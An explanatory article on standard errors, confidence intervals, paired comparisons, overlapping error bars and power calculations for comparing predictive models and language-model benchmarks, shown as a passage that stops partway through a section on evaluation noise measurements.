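# Standard errors and confidence intervals in model comparison, and why a precisely measured difference can still be a fragile conclusion

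## The average loss on a test set and its standard error

A predictive model turns information about a case into a prediction, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather charts or a patient's risk of stroke from a medical record. To find out which of two models predicts better, researchers usually run both on a test set, a collection of cases not used to fit either model, and score each prediction against what happened. This score is called the loss, and the model with the lower average loss is judged better.

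The average depends on which cases are in the test set. With a different thousand patients, each model's average would be a little higher or lower, and the order of the two might change. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation, and a confidence interval expresses it as a range. Both are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a difference many standard errors from zero may still depend on the choice of loss or on a few unusual cases.

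Researchers want to know the expected loss $\mu$, the average loss over the whole population of cases from which the test set comes. They cannot compute it, because the population includes cases that do not exist yet, so they estimate it with $\bar L$, the average loss on the test set. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the older names "expected risk" for $\mu$ and "empirical risk" for $\bar L$. Below, $L_i$ is the loss on case $i$ and $n$ is the number of test cases.

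### Four ways to score a prediction

| Loss | Formula for one case | Prediction | Outcome and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 0 if the predicted class is right, 1 if it is wrong | "rain" | rain: 0; dry: 1 |
| Squared error | $(y-\hat y)^2$, for outcome $y$ and prediction $\hat y$ | 21 °C | 24 °C: 9 |
| Log loss | $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability given to what happened | 80% chance of rain | rain: 0.22; dry: 1.61 |
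| Brier score | $(p-y)^2$, with $y$ = 1 if the event happened and 0 if not | 80% chance of rain | rain: 0.04; dry: 0.64 |

The average 0–1 error is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is the accuracy. Both ignore how confident the forecaster was, because a 51% and a 99% chance of rain both count as "rain". The Brier score and the log loss reward confidence in correct forecasts, but they differ greatly in how much they penalize confidence in wrong ones. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1% and it rains, the Brier score is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, and the log loss is 6.9. If the forecaster gave rain a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite.

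Squared error is in squared units (degrees squared, in the table), so researchers usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error over the test set.

For a continuous outcome such as temperature, log loss uses a probability density instead of a probability. If the forecast is a normal curve centred on 21 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the day reaches 24 °C, the density there is 0.065 and the log loss is 2.74. Densities can exceed 1, so log loss can be negative. Many papers flip the sign and report the average as the test log-likelihood, for which higher is better. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) write it as $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid \mathcal D)$, where $\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal D)$ is the density the model predicts after being fitted to the training data $\mathcal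 D$.

### From the spread of the losses to the standard error

Suppose the test cases are independent draws from the population. Each loss is then a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and some variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum of two random quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, and independence makes the covariance zero. The sum of $n$ losses therefore has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so

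$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar L)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Since $\sigma$ is unknown, the analyst puts in the standard deviation of the observed losses:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-\bar L)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar L)\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The standard deviation $s$ measures how much the loss varies from one patient to another. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of $s$ but does not make it smaller. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average loss, and it shrinks slowly as the test set grows. Halving it takes four times as many cases, and cutting it by a factor of a hundred takes ten thousand times as many (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Papers sometimes print "error bars" without making clear which of the two they show, even though on 1,000 cases the standard deviation is about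 32 times the standard error. *Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh note for machine learning students, warns against this.

A classifier that gets 200 of 1,000 test cases wrong has an error rate of 20%. Because each loss is either 0 or 1, the variance of the losses is $\bar L(1-\bar L)$, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the standard error of the error rate is 0.4/√1,000 ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

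This shortcut also helps in planning the size of a test set. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the error rate is 50%, so 2,500 cases are enough to keep the standard error of any error rate to one percentage point or less. But the shortcut holds only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the technical report on the Llama 3 language models had used it even for scores that give partial credit. Scores with partial credit vary less around the same mean, so those standard errors tended to be too large. The general formula with $s$ works for both kinds of score.

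### The 95% confidence interval and its misreadings

Getting from a standard error to a range takes the central limit theorem. It concerns the average of many independent quantities that share one distribution with finite variance. As their number grows, the distribution of the average approaches a normal curve, whatever the distribution of the single quantities. A 0–1 loss takes only two values and looks nothing like a bell. The average of a thousand such losses still falls within one standard error of the expected loss about two thirds of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. Hence the usual 95% confidence interval:

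$$\bar L \pm 1.96\times\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the classifier with 20% errors it runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. Some authors, Deshpande and colleagues among them, round 1.96 up to 2.

The 95% is a property of the method. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 20%, and a hundred research groups each draw 1,000 fresh cases and compute an interval. About 95 of those intervals will contain 20%. The other five or so will not, and a group cannot tell from its own interval whether it is one of them. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, insisted on this long-run interpretation.

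The true error rate is a fixed number, so it either lies in this one interval, 17.5% to 22.5%, or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the belief that such an interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value among 25 common misinterpretations. Attaching a 95% probability to a range also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each error rate was before the data came in. Statisticians call the resulting range a credible interval.

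With a large test set and a vague prior, a credible interval is close to a confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a formula for a credible interval that assumes in advance that every error rate is equally plausible. For 200 errors in 1,000 cases, the interval is about 17.6% to 22.6%. The distinction matters more when the test set is small or when there is good prior reason to doubt the result.

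Training does not seem to correct the misreading. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In one of them, 562 Dutch psychology students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. That figure probably overstates the confusion, because the questionnaire counted the everyday phrase "we can be 95% confident" as false, and later researchers criticised its method. Other studies in the review still support the same conclusion.

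A related mistake is to treat the interval as a forecast of the next test result. If a second group scores the same classifier on another 1,000 cases, chance affects both averages, so the gap between them has a standard error √2 times that of a single average, or 1.8 points. The second average has about an 83% chance of landing inside the first interval, as Greenland and colleagues also note. In surveys that Lytsy and colleagues cover, published researchers in psychology and medicine tended to expect 95%.

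### An interval for RMSE

RMSE needs one more step, because it is the square root of a mean and not itself a mean. Taking the root of each squared error first does not help: that gives the absolute errors, and their average is a different measure. The way round is to find the standard error of the mean squared error, which is an ordinary average, and carry it through the square root. For a small change $d$ in a mean squared error $m$,

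$$\sqrt{m+d}\approx\sqrt m+\frac{d}{2\sqrt m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{RMSE})\approx\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{MSE})}{2\times \mathrm{RMSE}}.$$

The R software package loo uses this approximation in its source file *loo predictive metric*.

If 450 temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 9.0 and their squared errors have a standard deviation of 12.7, the standard error of the mean squared error is 12.7/√450 = 0.6. The RMSE is 3.0 °C, with a standard error of 0.6/(2 × 3.0) = 0.1 °C and a 95% confidence interval of 2.80 to 3.20 °C.

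Deshpande and colleagues instead compute the interval for the mean squared error and then take the square root of each end. In the example, 7.82 to 10.18 becomes 2.80 to 3.19 °C, which extends slightly further below the estimate than above it. The two methods give noticeably different intervals only when the standard error is a sizeable fraction of the mean squared error, and in that case neither interval is very reliable.

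The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. The analyst draws $n$ cases from the test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the RMSE. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for fast approximations to climate models of potentially habitable exoplanets, reports bootstrap intervals for RMSE. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many cases and reserves it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. Redrawing cases one at a time also treats them as independent, just as the formula does.

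### What the calculation assumes

Four conditions have to hold before a standard error deserves its usual reading.

1. The test cases are independent. Ten questions about the same passage of text are not, and the formula then usually gives too small a standard error.
2. The losses have a finite variance, and the test set allows a fair estimate of it. The 0–1 error and the Brier score lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is always finite. Squared error and log loss have no ceiling, and a few enormous values can dominate $s$ or, worse, be missing from the test set altogether.
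3. There are enough cases for the average to be close to normally distributed. In simulations of accuracy scores by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 cases covered the truth only 92.5% of the time.
4. Future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays as it was.

A larger test set makes the normal approximation more accurate, but it does not make dependent cases independent or correct for a change in the population.

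For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which *Machine Learning* covers, gives a margin of error without the normal approximation. It guarantees that the probability of the test average missing the expected loss by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, for any number $n$ of independent cases. With 1,000 cases, setting that bound to 5% gives a margin of 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 from the standard error. The resulting interval is about 1.7 times as wide, which is why few people use this method when they have a thousand cases.

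### The question behind the interval

Even when all four conditions hold, the interval reflects only how much this fitted model's average loss would vary across test sets from the same source. It does not show whether the same training method would do as well if someone ran it again, as the University of Edinburgh note stresses.

The standard error also depends on viewing the test cases as a sample from something larger. Miller makes this explicit for tests of language models by treating the questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Someone who cares only about the questions on the list has no such sampling error. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy on that list is 80%, and the only uncertainty comes from any randomness in its answers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions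 from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, they call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

A small standard error means that the measured difference would probably change little with a new random draw of test cases. The conclusion is still fragile if another modest and reasonable change would reverse it, such as replacing log loss with squared error, removing a few test cases, or training both models again. For example, if model A beats model B by ten standard errors on log loss but loses on squared error, the claim that A predicts better is fragile, however many test cases were used.

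## The interval for a difference, and what overlapping intervals show

Researchers can be sure which of two models is better without knowing precisely how good either of them is. In an example from the University of Edinburgh note, model A's loss is 0.1 lower than model B's on each of 1,000 test cases, while each model's average loss has a standard error of 0.5. Each model's 95% confidence interval is almost 2 units wide, and the two intervals overlap along 95% of their length, but A is still surely the better model for cases like these. The standard errors are large because the losses vary enormously from case to case. A harder or easier mix of test cases would raise or lower both averages, but the gap between them would stay at 0.1.

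Judging which model is better therefore requires an interval for the difference in average loss, because an interval for one model's average loss only shows how good that model is.

### Paired and unpaired standard errors

Suppose two hospitals each test a different stroke model on their own random sample from the same population of patients. The two test sets are independent, so the variances of the two averages add, for a difference just as for a sum:

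$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

Miller points out that anyone can use this formula to compare scores from two reports, even if each used a different random subset of a benchmark's questions.

More often, researchers run both models on the same cases. They can then subtract one loss from the other on each case and treat these paired differences like any other list of losses. Let $d_i = L_{B,i}-L_{A,i}$, so that a positive difference favours A, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of the differences. Then

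$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{95\% interval: } \bar d\pm1.96\times\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

The average difference $\bar d$ is the same whether or not the analyst pairs the cases. Only the standard error changes, and the change depends on the correlation $r$ between the two models' losses, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when the two models tend to do badly on the same cases:

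$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

The last term comes from the covariance, which is zero for independent test sets but usually not for a shared one. If both models have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ times that value, where $r$ is the correlation. The factor is 1.41 when the correlation is 0, 1.00 when it is 0.5, and 0.45 when it is 0.9. In the Edinburgh example, the correlation is 1 and the paired standard error is zero.

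Two models' losses are usually positively correlated, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question is hard for almost any model. Miller expects this correlation even between unrelated models, and calls the resulting gain in precision "free".

Take the classifier from the previous section, which got 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and call it A. A second classifier, B, gets 230 of the same 1,000 cases wrong. The results break down as follows:

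| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 740 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 170 |

A's error rate is 20% and B's is 23%, with standard errors of 1.26 and 1.33 percentage points. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.84 points, which gives a 95% interval of −0.6 to 6.6 points. This interval includes zero, so an analyst who ignored the pairing could not tell which classifier is better.

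The paired calculation uses the difference between the two classifiers' losses on each case. The difference is zero on the 910 cases where both are right or both are wrong, +1 on the 60 that only B got wrong, and −1 on the 30 that only A got wrong. The mean difference is 0.03, or 3 points, and the standard deviation is 0.30. The standard error is 0.94 points, about half the unpaired figure, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, all in A's favour. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.74, and using it in the formula above gives the same standard error.

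The two separate standard errors are not enough for this calculation, which also requires $r$. For this reason Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever they evaluate two or more models. In *Inference by Eye* (2005), the psychologists Cumming and Finch call the separate intervals irrelevant to a paired comparison. Depending on the correlation, the margin of error for the difference can range from practically zero to about twice the margin for either average.

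### What it means when two bars touch

A difference between two models is statistically significant at the 5% level when its own 95% interval excludes zero, or equivalently when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same expected loss. Published charts usually show one error bar per model, and many readers judge the difference to be significant if the two 95% intervals don't overlap and not significant if they do.

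When two independent averages have the same standard error, SE, each 95% interval extends 1.96 SE from its average, so the intervals touch when the averages are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE. A difference between 2.77 and 3.92 SE is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

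| What the chart shows | Gap between the averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One-standard-error bars just touch | 2.00 SE | 0.16 |
| 95% intervals overlap by 59% of one arm | 2.77 SE | 0.05 |
| 95% intervals overlap by half of one arm | 2.94 SE | 0.04 |
| One-standard-error bars are one SE apart | 3.00 SE | 0.03 |
| 95% intervals just touch | 3.92 SE | 0.006 |

(An arm is the distance from the average to one end of the interval.)

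*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) turns these figures into a rule of thumb. The difference between two independent means is significant at about the 5% level if their 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the average arm, where an arm is the distance from a mean to one end of its interval. It is significant at about the 1% level if the intervals do not overlap at all. If the bars show one standard error instead, the difference is significant at about the 5% level when the gap between them is at least about one standard error. Cumming tested the rule on samples and intervals of different sizes and found it accurate enough when each sample has at least 10 cases and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other. The rule is usually slightly conservative.

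Cumming's rule of thumb does not apply when both classifiers are tested on the same test set. The intervals for the two classifiers above, 17.5% to 22.5% and 20.4% to 25.6%, overlap by about 80% of an arm, so by the rule the difference is not significant. That would be correct for two independent test sets, where the p-value is 0.10, but with a shared test set the paired p-value is 0.0015.

The table also shows why error bars need a label. Two bars that just touch mean a p-value of 0.006 if they are 95% intervals and 0.16 if they are one-standard-error bars, and the two kinds look the same on a chart. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that AI developers who plot error bars almost always plot one standard error, often without labelling it. Readers tend to take such a bar as near-certain to contain the true value, although it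 does so only about 68% of the time. In Arawjo's opening example, one language model's bar does not overlap its rivals' bars until Arawjo doubles the length of them all. Doubling the bars removes a false impression of certainty, but the overlap does not show that the models are equally good.

If the one-standard-error bars of two independent averages overlap, the difference is never significant at the 5% level, because the gap is less than 1.41 standard errors of the difference. This rule doesn't hold when the models share a test set, as in the Edinburgh example, where the bars overlap almost completely and A is still clearly better.

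### Why separate intervals are conclusive and overlapping ones are not

Half of the overlap rule is correct. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, whatever the correlation between the losses. The proof takes two lines. Because $r$ cannot be lower than −1,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B\;\le\;\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2+2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B=(\mathrm{SE}_A+\mathrm{SE}_B)^2 .$$

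The standard error of the difference is therefore never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. If the intervals do not overlap, the gap between the averages exceeds $1.96\,(\mathrm{SE}_A+\mathrm{SE}_B)$. The gap then also exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, so the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Overlap between 95% intervals shows only that the gap is smaller than $1.96\,(\mathrm{SE}_A+\mathrm{SE}_B)$, and the threshold for significance may be far lower. *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2017) gives an example from US Census Bureau data on commuting. In 2011 the average journey to work took 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.10. The 90% intervals overlap (24.20 to 24.82 and 23.95 to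 24.27), but the 90% interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, excludes zero.

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the evidence against equality is strong. *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) describes a Texas survey in which 67% of children in grades 4 to 6, but only 42% in grades 7 and 8, agreed that students must wear bicycle helmets. The two intervals overlapped slightly, but the p-value for the difference was 0.0099.

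When two models are evaluated on the same test set, their confidence intervals can overlap a lot even if the difference between them is significant. In *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong and Poirier calculate how much the 95% intervals of two estimates with equal standard errors can overlap while the difference is still significant. The limit is just under half the length of an interval when the correlation between the estimates is 0.5, and more than 80% when it is 0.95.

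*The Significance of Differences Interval* (Radean, 2023) shows that the overlap rule and the proper test use the same threshold only when the correlation between the two estimates is exactly −1. For two models, this would require B to do better than its average by a proportional amount whenever A did worse than its own, and few pairs of models come close to that.

A significant difference may still be too small to matter, as Radean also stresses. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 20.0% and 20.6%, each measured on its own 100,000 cases. Their 95% intervals do not overlap, yet the interval for the difference runs from about 0.25 to 0.95 points. If switching to the better model is worthwhile only for an improvement of a full point, the lack of overlap does not justify switching. Miratrix, in *Calibrating error bars to ease group comparisons*, cites Radean for the different claim that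 the interval for the difference may include zero even when the separate intervals do not overlap. The proof above rules this out for intervals of 1.96 standard errors.

### Is the overlap rule good enough?

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, found more than 60 articles in health science journals that used or recommended the overlap rule. Researchers who compare prediction methods make the same mistake. Part 2 of *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* describes several informal polls in which scientists saw three pairs of error bars and had to pick out the methods that were statistically equivalent. A large majority wrongly chose a pair whose intervals overlapped but whose difference was significant.

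The rule is defensible because readers often have only the published intervals, and anyone who claims a difference only when the intervals don't overlap will make few false claims. With independent averages and equal standard errors, the rule gives a false positive about 0.6% of the time when the models are equally good, compared with 5% for the standard test. Some researchers choose it for that reason. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics*, a study of German insurance claims, uses non-overlap as a deliberately conservative check on its bar charts and gives the formal tests in an appendix. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, recommend ways to use overlap where no standard test exists. Schenker and Gentleman accept the rule for formal testing only when the analyst understands its defects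 and lacks the information for a better method.

This caution means that real differences are missed. Suppose one model is better by just enough that the standard test would detect the difference 80% of the time. With two independent test sets and equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only 51% of the time. If the models share a test set and their losses have a correlation of 0.5, a difference that the paired test detects 80% of the time separates the intervals only 13% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the intervals separate only about 3 times in 10,000.

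Caution about claiming a difference also does not help when the goal is to show that there is none. A company may want to show that a cheaper model is as good as the current one, or that an update has done no harm, and treating overlap as proof of equality makes either conclusion far too easy to reach. In the example of the two classifiers, a company that replaced A with B because their intervals overlap would get about three more errors per hundred cases.

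Computing an interval for the difference from the published intervals is usually better than checking whether they overlap. Dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, and for independent test sets the unpaired formula then gives the interval for the difference.

With a shared test set, the reader still doesn't know the correlation but can work out how high it would have to be for the difference to be significant. The two classifiers' gap of 3 points is significant if the standard error of the difference is below 3/1.96 = 1.53 points. Putting 1.53, 1.26 and 1.33 into the formula for the paired standard error and solving for $r$ gives about 0.31. The correlation could easily be higher than that if the classifiers tend to do badly on the same cases, so a reader with only the published intervals should suspect a real difference and ask for the losses on each case.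 The reader would have much less reason to do so if the required correlation were 0.98.

Radean examined every article that two leading political science journals published in 2016. In 55% of them, the intervals of the compared estimates overlapped and the article gave no other information about the difference.

### Bars designed for comparison

If readers are going to judge by overlap whatever statisticians tell them, one solution is to draw bars for which the overlap rule is true. The bars should touch exactly when the difference reaches significance. If each bar extends $a$ standard errors from its average, then

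$$a\,(\mathrm{SE}_A+\mathrm{SE}_B)=1.96\times\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}}.$$

For independent averages with equal standard errors, $a$ is 1.96/√2 = 1.39, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 83%. *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means* (Goldstein and Healy, 1995) proposed intervals of this kind for publications such as tables of school performance, where each reader wants to compare a different few schools. The method keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level on average across pairs of schools, but not for every pair.

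The 83% level is right only under those two conditions. In an example from Miratrix, the multiplier rises from 1.39 when the two standard errors are equal to 1.64 when one is more than four times the other. A positive correlation $r$ lowers the multiplier, to $1.39\sqrt{1-r}$ when the standard errors are equal. The 83% bars for the two classifiers above still overlap because their calculation doesn't account for the shared test set.

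A different construction can take account of it. *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* (Corotto, 2020) describes "comparative" confidence intervals, an idea that goes back to the statistician John Tukey. The analyst computes the margin of error for the difference, then draws half of it on either side of each average. For the two classifiers the paired margin is 1.85 points, so each bar extends 0.93 points from its average. A's bar runs from 19.1% to 20.9% and B's from 22.1% to 23.9%. The bars do not overlap, which agrees with the paired test.

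With three or more models, each pair has its own standard error of the difference, and one set of bars may not suit every pair. Wright and colleagues describe an alternative for comparing many estimates with a single reference. The reference keeps its ordinary 95% interval, and every other estimate gets a bar that extends

$$w=1.96\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{ref}}^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}-\mathrm{SE}_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

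in each direction. The bar touches the reference interval exactly when the difference from the reference reaches significance, but two such bars cannot be compared with each other. The formula also assumes independence. On a shared test set the paired standard error would replace the square root, and when it is smaller than $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{ref}}$, as it is for the two classifiers, $w$ is negative and there is no bar to draw.

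Cumming objects to all such bars because they look exactly like ordinary 95% intervals. A reader who mistakes an 83% interval for a 95% one will think each model's average loss is known more precisely than it is. Corotto's bars for the two classifiers are even narrower, less than 40% as wide as the ordinary intervals, and are useless for judging how good either model is.

With only two models, none of this is necessary. Cumming and Finch recommend plotting the difference, with its own interval, on a separate axis beside the two averages. For the two classifiers, that means a point at 3 percentage points with a bar from 1.1 to 4.9, and the reader only has to check whether the bar crosses zero.

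## How many test cases a comparison needs

The two classifiers from the previous section differ by 3 points on 1,000 shared test cases, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. The better classifier might make anywhere from about one to nearly five fewer errors per hundred cases. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an interval half as wide would take 4,000 cases, and one a tenth as wide would take 100,000.

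This square-root law also limits how small a difference a benchmark (a standard test set that many groups use) can detect. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well language models understand music, measured this limit on subsets of its questions. The smallest gap it could detect between models was 12 points with 75 questions and 6 points with four times as many (300).

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

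The power of a comparison is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true difference has a stated size. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 1 point, so a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 points, the measured gap falls short about half the time, and the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the usual target, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

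$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\times\mathrm{SE}=2.80\times\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is again the standard deviation of the paired differences.

For the two classifiers, this is 2.80 × 0.94 = 2.6 points. With two independent test sets of 1,000 cases each, it would be 5.2 points. Matching the paired precision would then take about 3,800 cases for each classifier.

When every score is right or wrong, $s_d$ depends almost entirely on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If this happens on a share $q$ of the test cases, the variance of the paired differences is $q-\delta^2$. The table gives the number of shared test cases needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

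| True difference in accuracy | Models disagree on 5% of cases | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |

Many published rankings use fewer cases than this. *PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in twelve languages, includes the calculation for its 322 test items. It uses a 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42. Pairs of its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so the minimum detectable difference among them is 3.6 points, but the largest gap is only 2.8 points. With only about 26 items in a single language, two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to be 34 points apart for the difference to be detectable. The benchmark gives no rankings by language.

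The minimum detectable difference is used to plan a comparison, and a measured gap can be smaller than it and still be significant. For example, a measured gap of 2.3 standard errors is significant even though the minimum detectable difference is 2.80. But low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. If the true gap is one standard error, any significant measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, nearly twice the true gap.

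### Miller's sample-size formula

Language models complicate the planning because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions that takes this into account:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

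- $\delta$ is the smallest true difference that the researchers want to be able to find.
- $z_{\alpha/2}$ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the 5% level.
- $z_\beta$ sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%.
- $\omega^2$ is the variance, from question to question, of the gap between the two models' expected scores. A model's expected score on a question is its average over all the answers it might give.
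- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's score when it answers the same question again, averaged over the questions.
- $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each question.

In Miller's example, the answers do not vary, so both $\sigma^2$ terms are zero, and $\omega^2$ is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level requires 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions. Raising the power to 90% would require about 1,300, and detecting a difference of 1.5 points with 80% power would require nearly 3,900. Miller concludes that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions.

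The value of 1/9 is slightly wrong for the case it is meant to describe, in which two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which gives 727 questions. The figure of 969 questions is right for a correlation of one third. Because the required number is sensitive to a correlation that researchers can only guess before the test, it is safer to estimate $\omega^2$ from earlier results on similar questions, as Miller also suggests.

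### What repeated answers can remove

The variance of a single model's average score splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the expected score on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$. The first part comes from the draw of questions, some of which are harder than others. The second comes from variation in the model's answers, and averaging the scores of $K$ answers to each question reduces it. Repeated answers make the scores on the chosen questions more precise but give no information about the questions left out.

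Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one answer per question, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance of a question's score, and random variation in the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance from the choice of questions.

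Miller applies this to a test of 198 questions. With one answer per question from each model, the minimum detectable difference is about 13 points. With ten answers per question it is about 7.5, and even with unlimited answers it would stay above 6.6. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers as asking the 198 questions ten times each, but would lower the minimum detectable difference to about 4 points. Repeated answers are therefore a substitute for new questions when new questions are scarce or expensive to write.

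The standard error has to be calculated from the 198 average scores, one per question, because treating the 1,980 answers as independent results would make it too small.

If a model answers in a single word and the developer can see the probability it gave to the correct one, that probability can serve as the score, which removes the second part of the variance. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is, makes its answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it. In the example above, a model at temperature zero would always get a true-or-false question right if its chance had been above 50%, and always get it wrong otherwise. The variance from varying answers falls to zero, but the variance from the draw of questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a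 single answer is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers to the same question can no longer reduce it.

Some power calculations account only for how much a model's answers vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) puts the run-to-run standard deviation of scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. It recommends 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 15 runs for 95% power. Those runs would show that the improvement is real on these particular tasks. Showing that it would also appear on other tasks of the same kind requires enough tasks.

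### Wang's measurements

Whether repeated answers are worth collecting depends on which part of the variance is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Wang calls the part from the draw of questions "data noise", the part from varying answers "prediction noise", and their sum "total noise", and computes them for the paired difference between every two models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times, so Wang could separate the two parts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, the leaderboard had one answer per task, so Wang could measure only the total.

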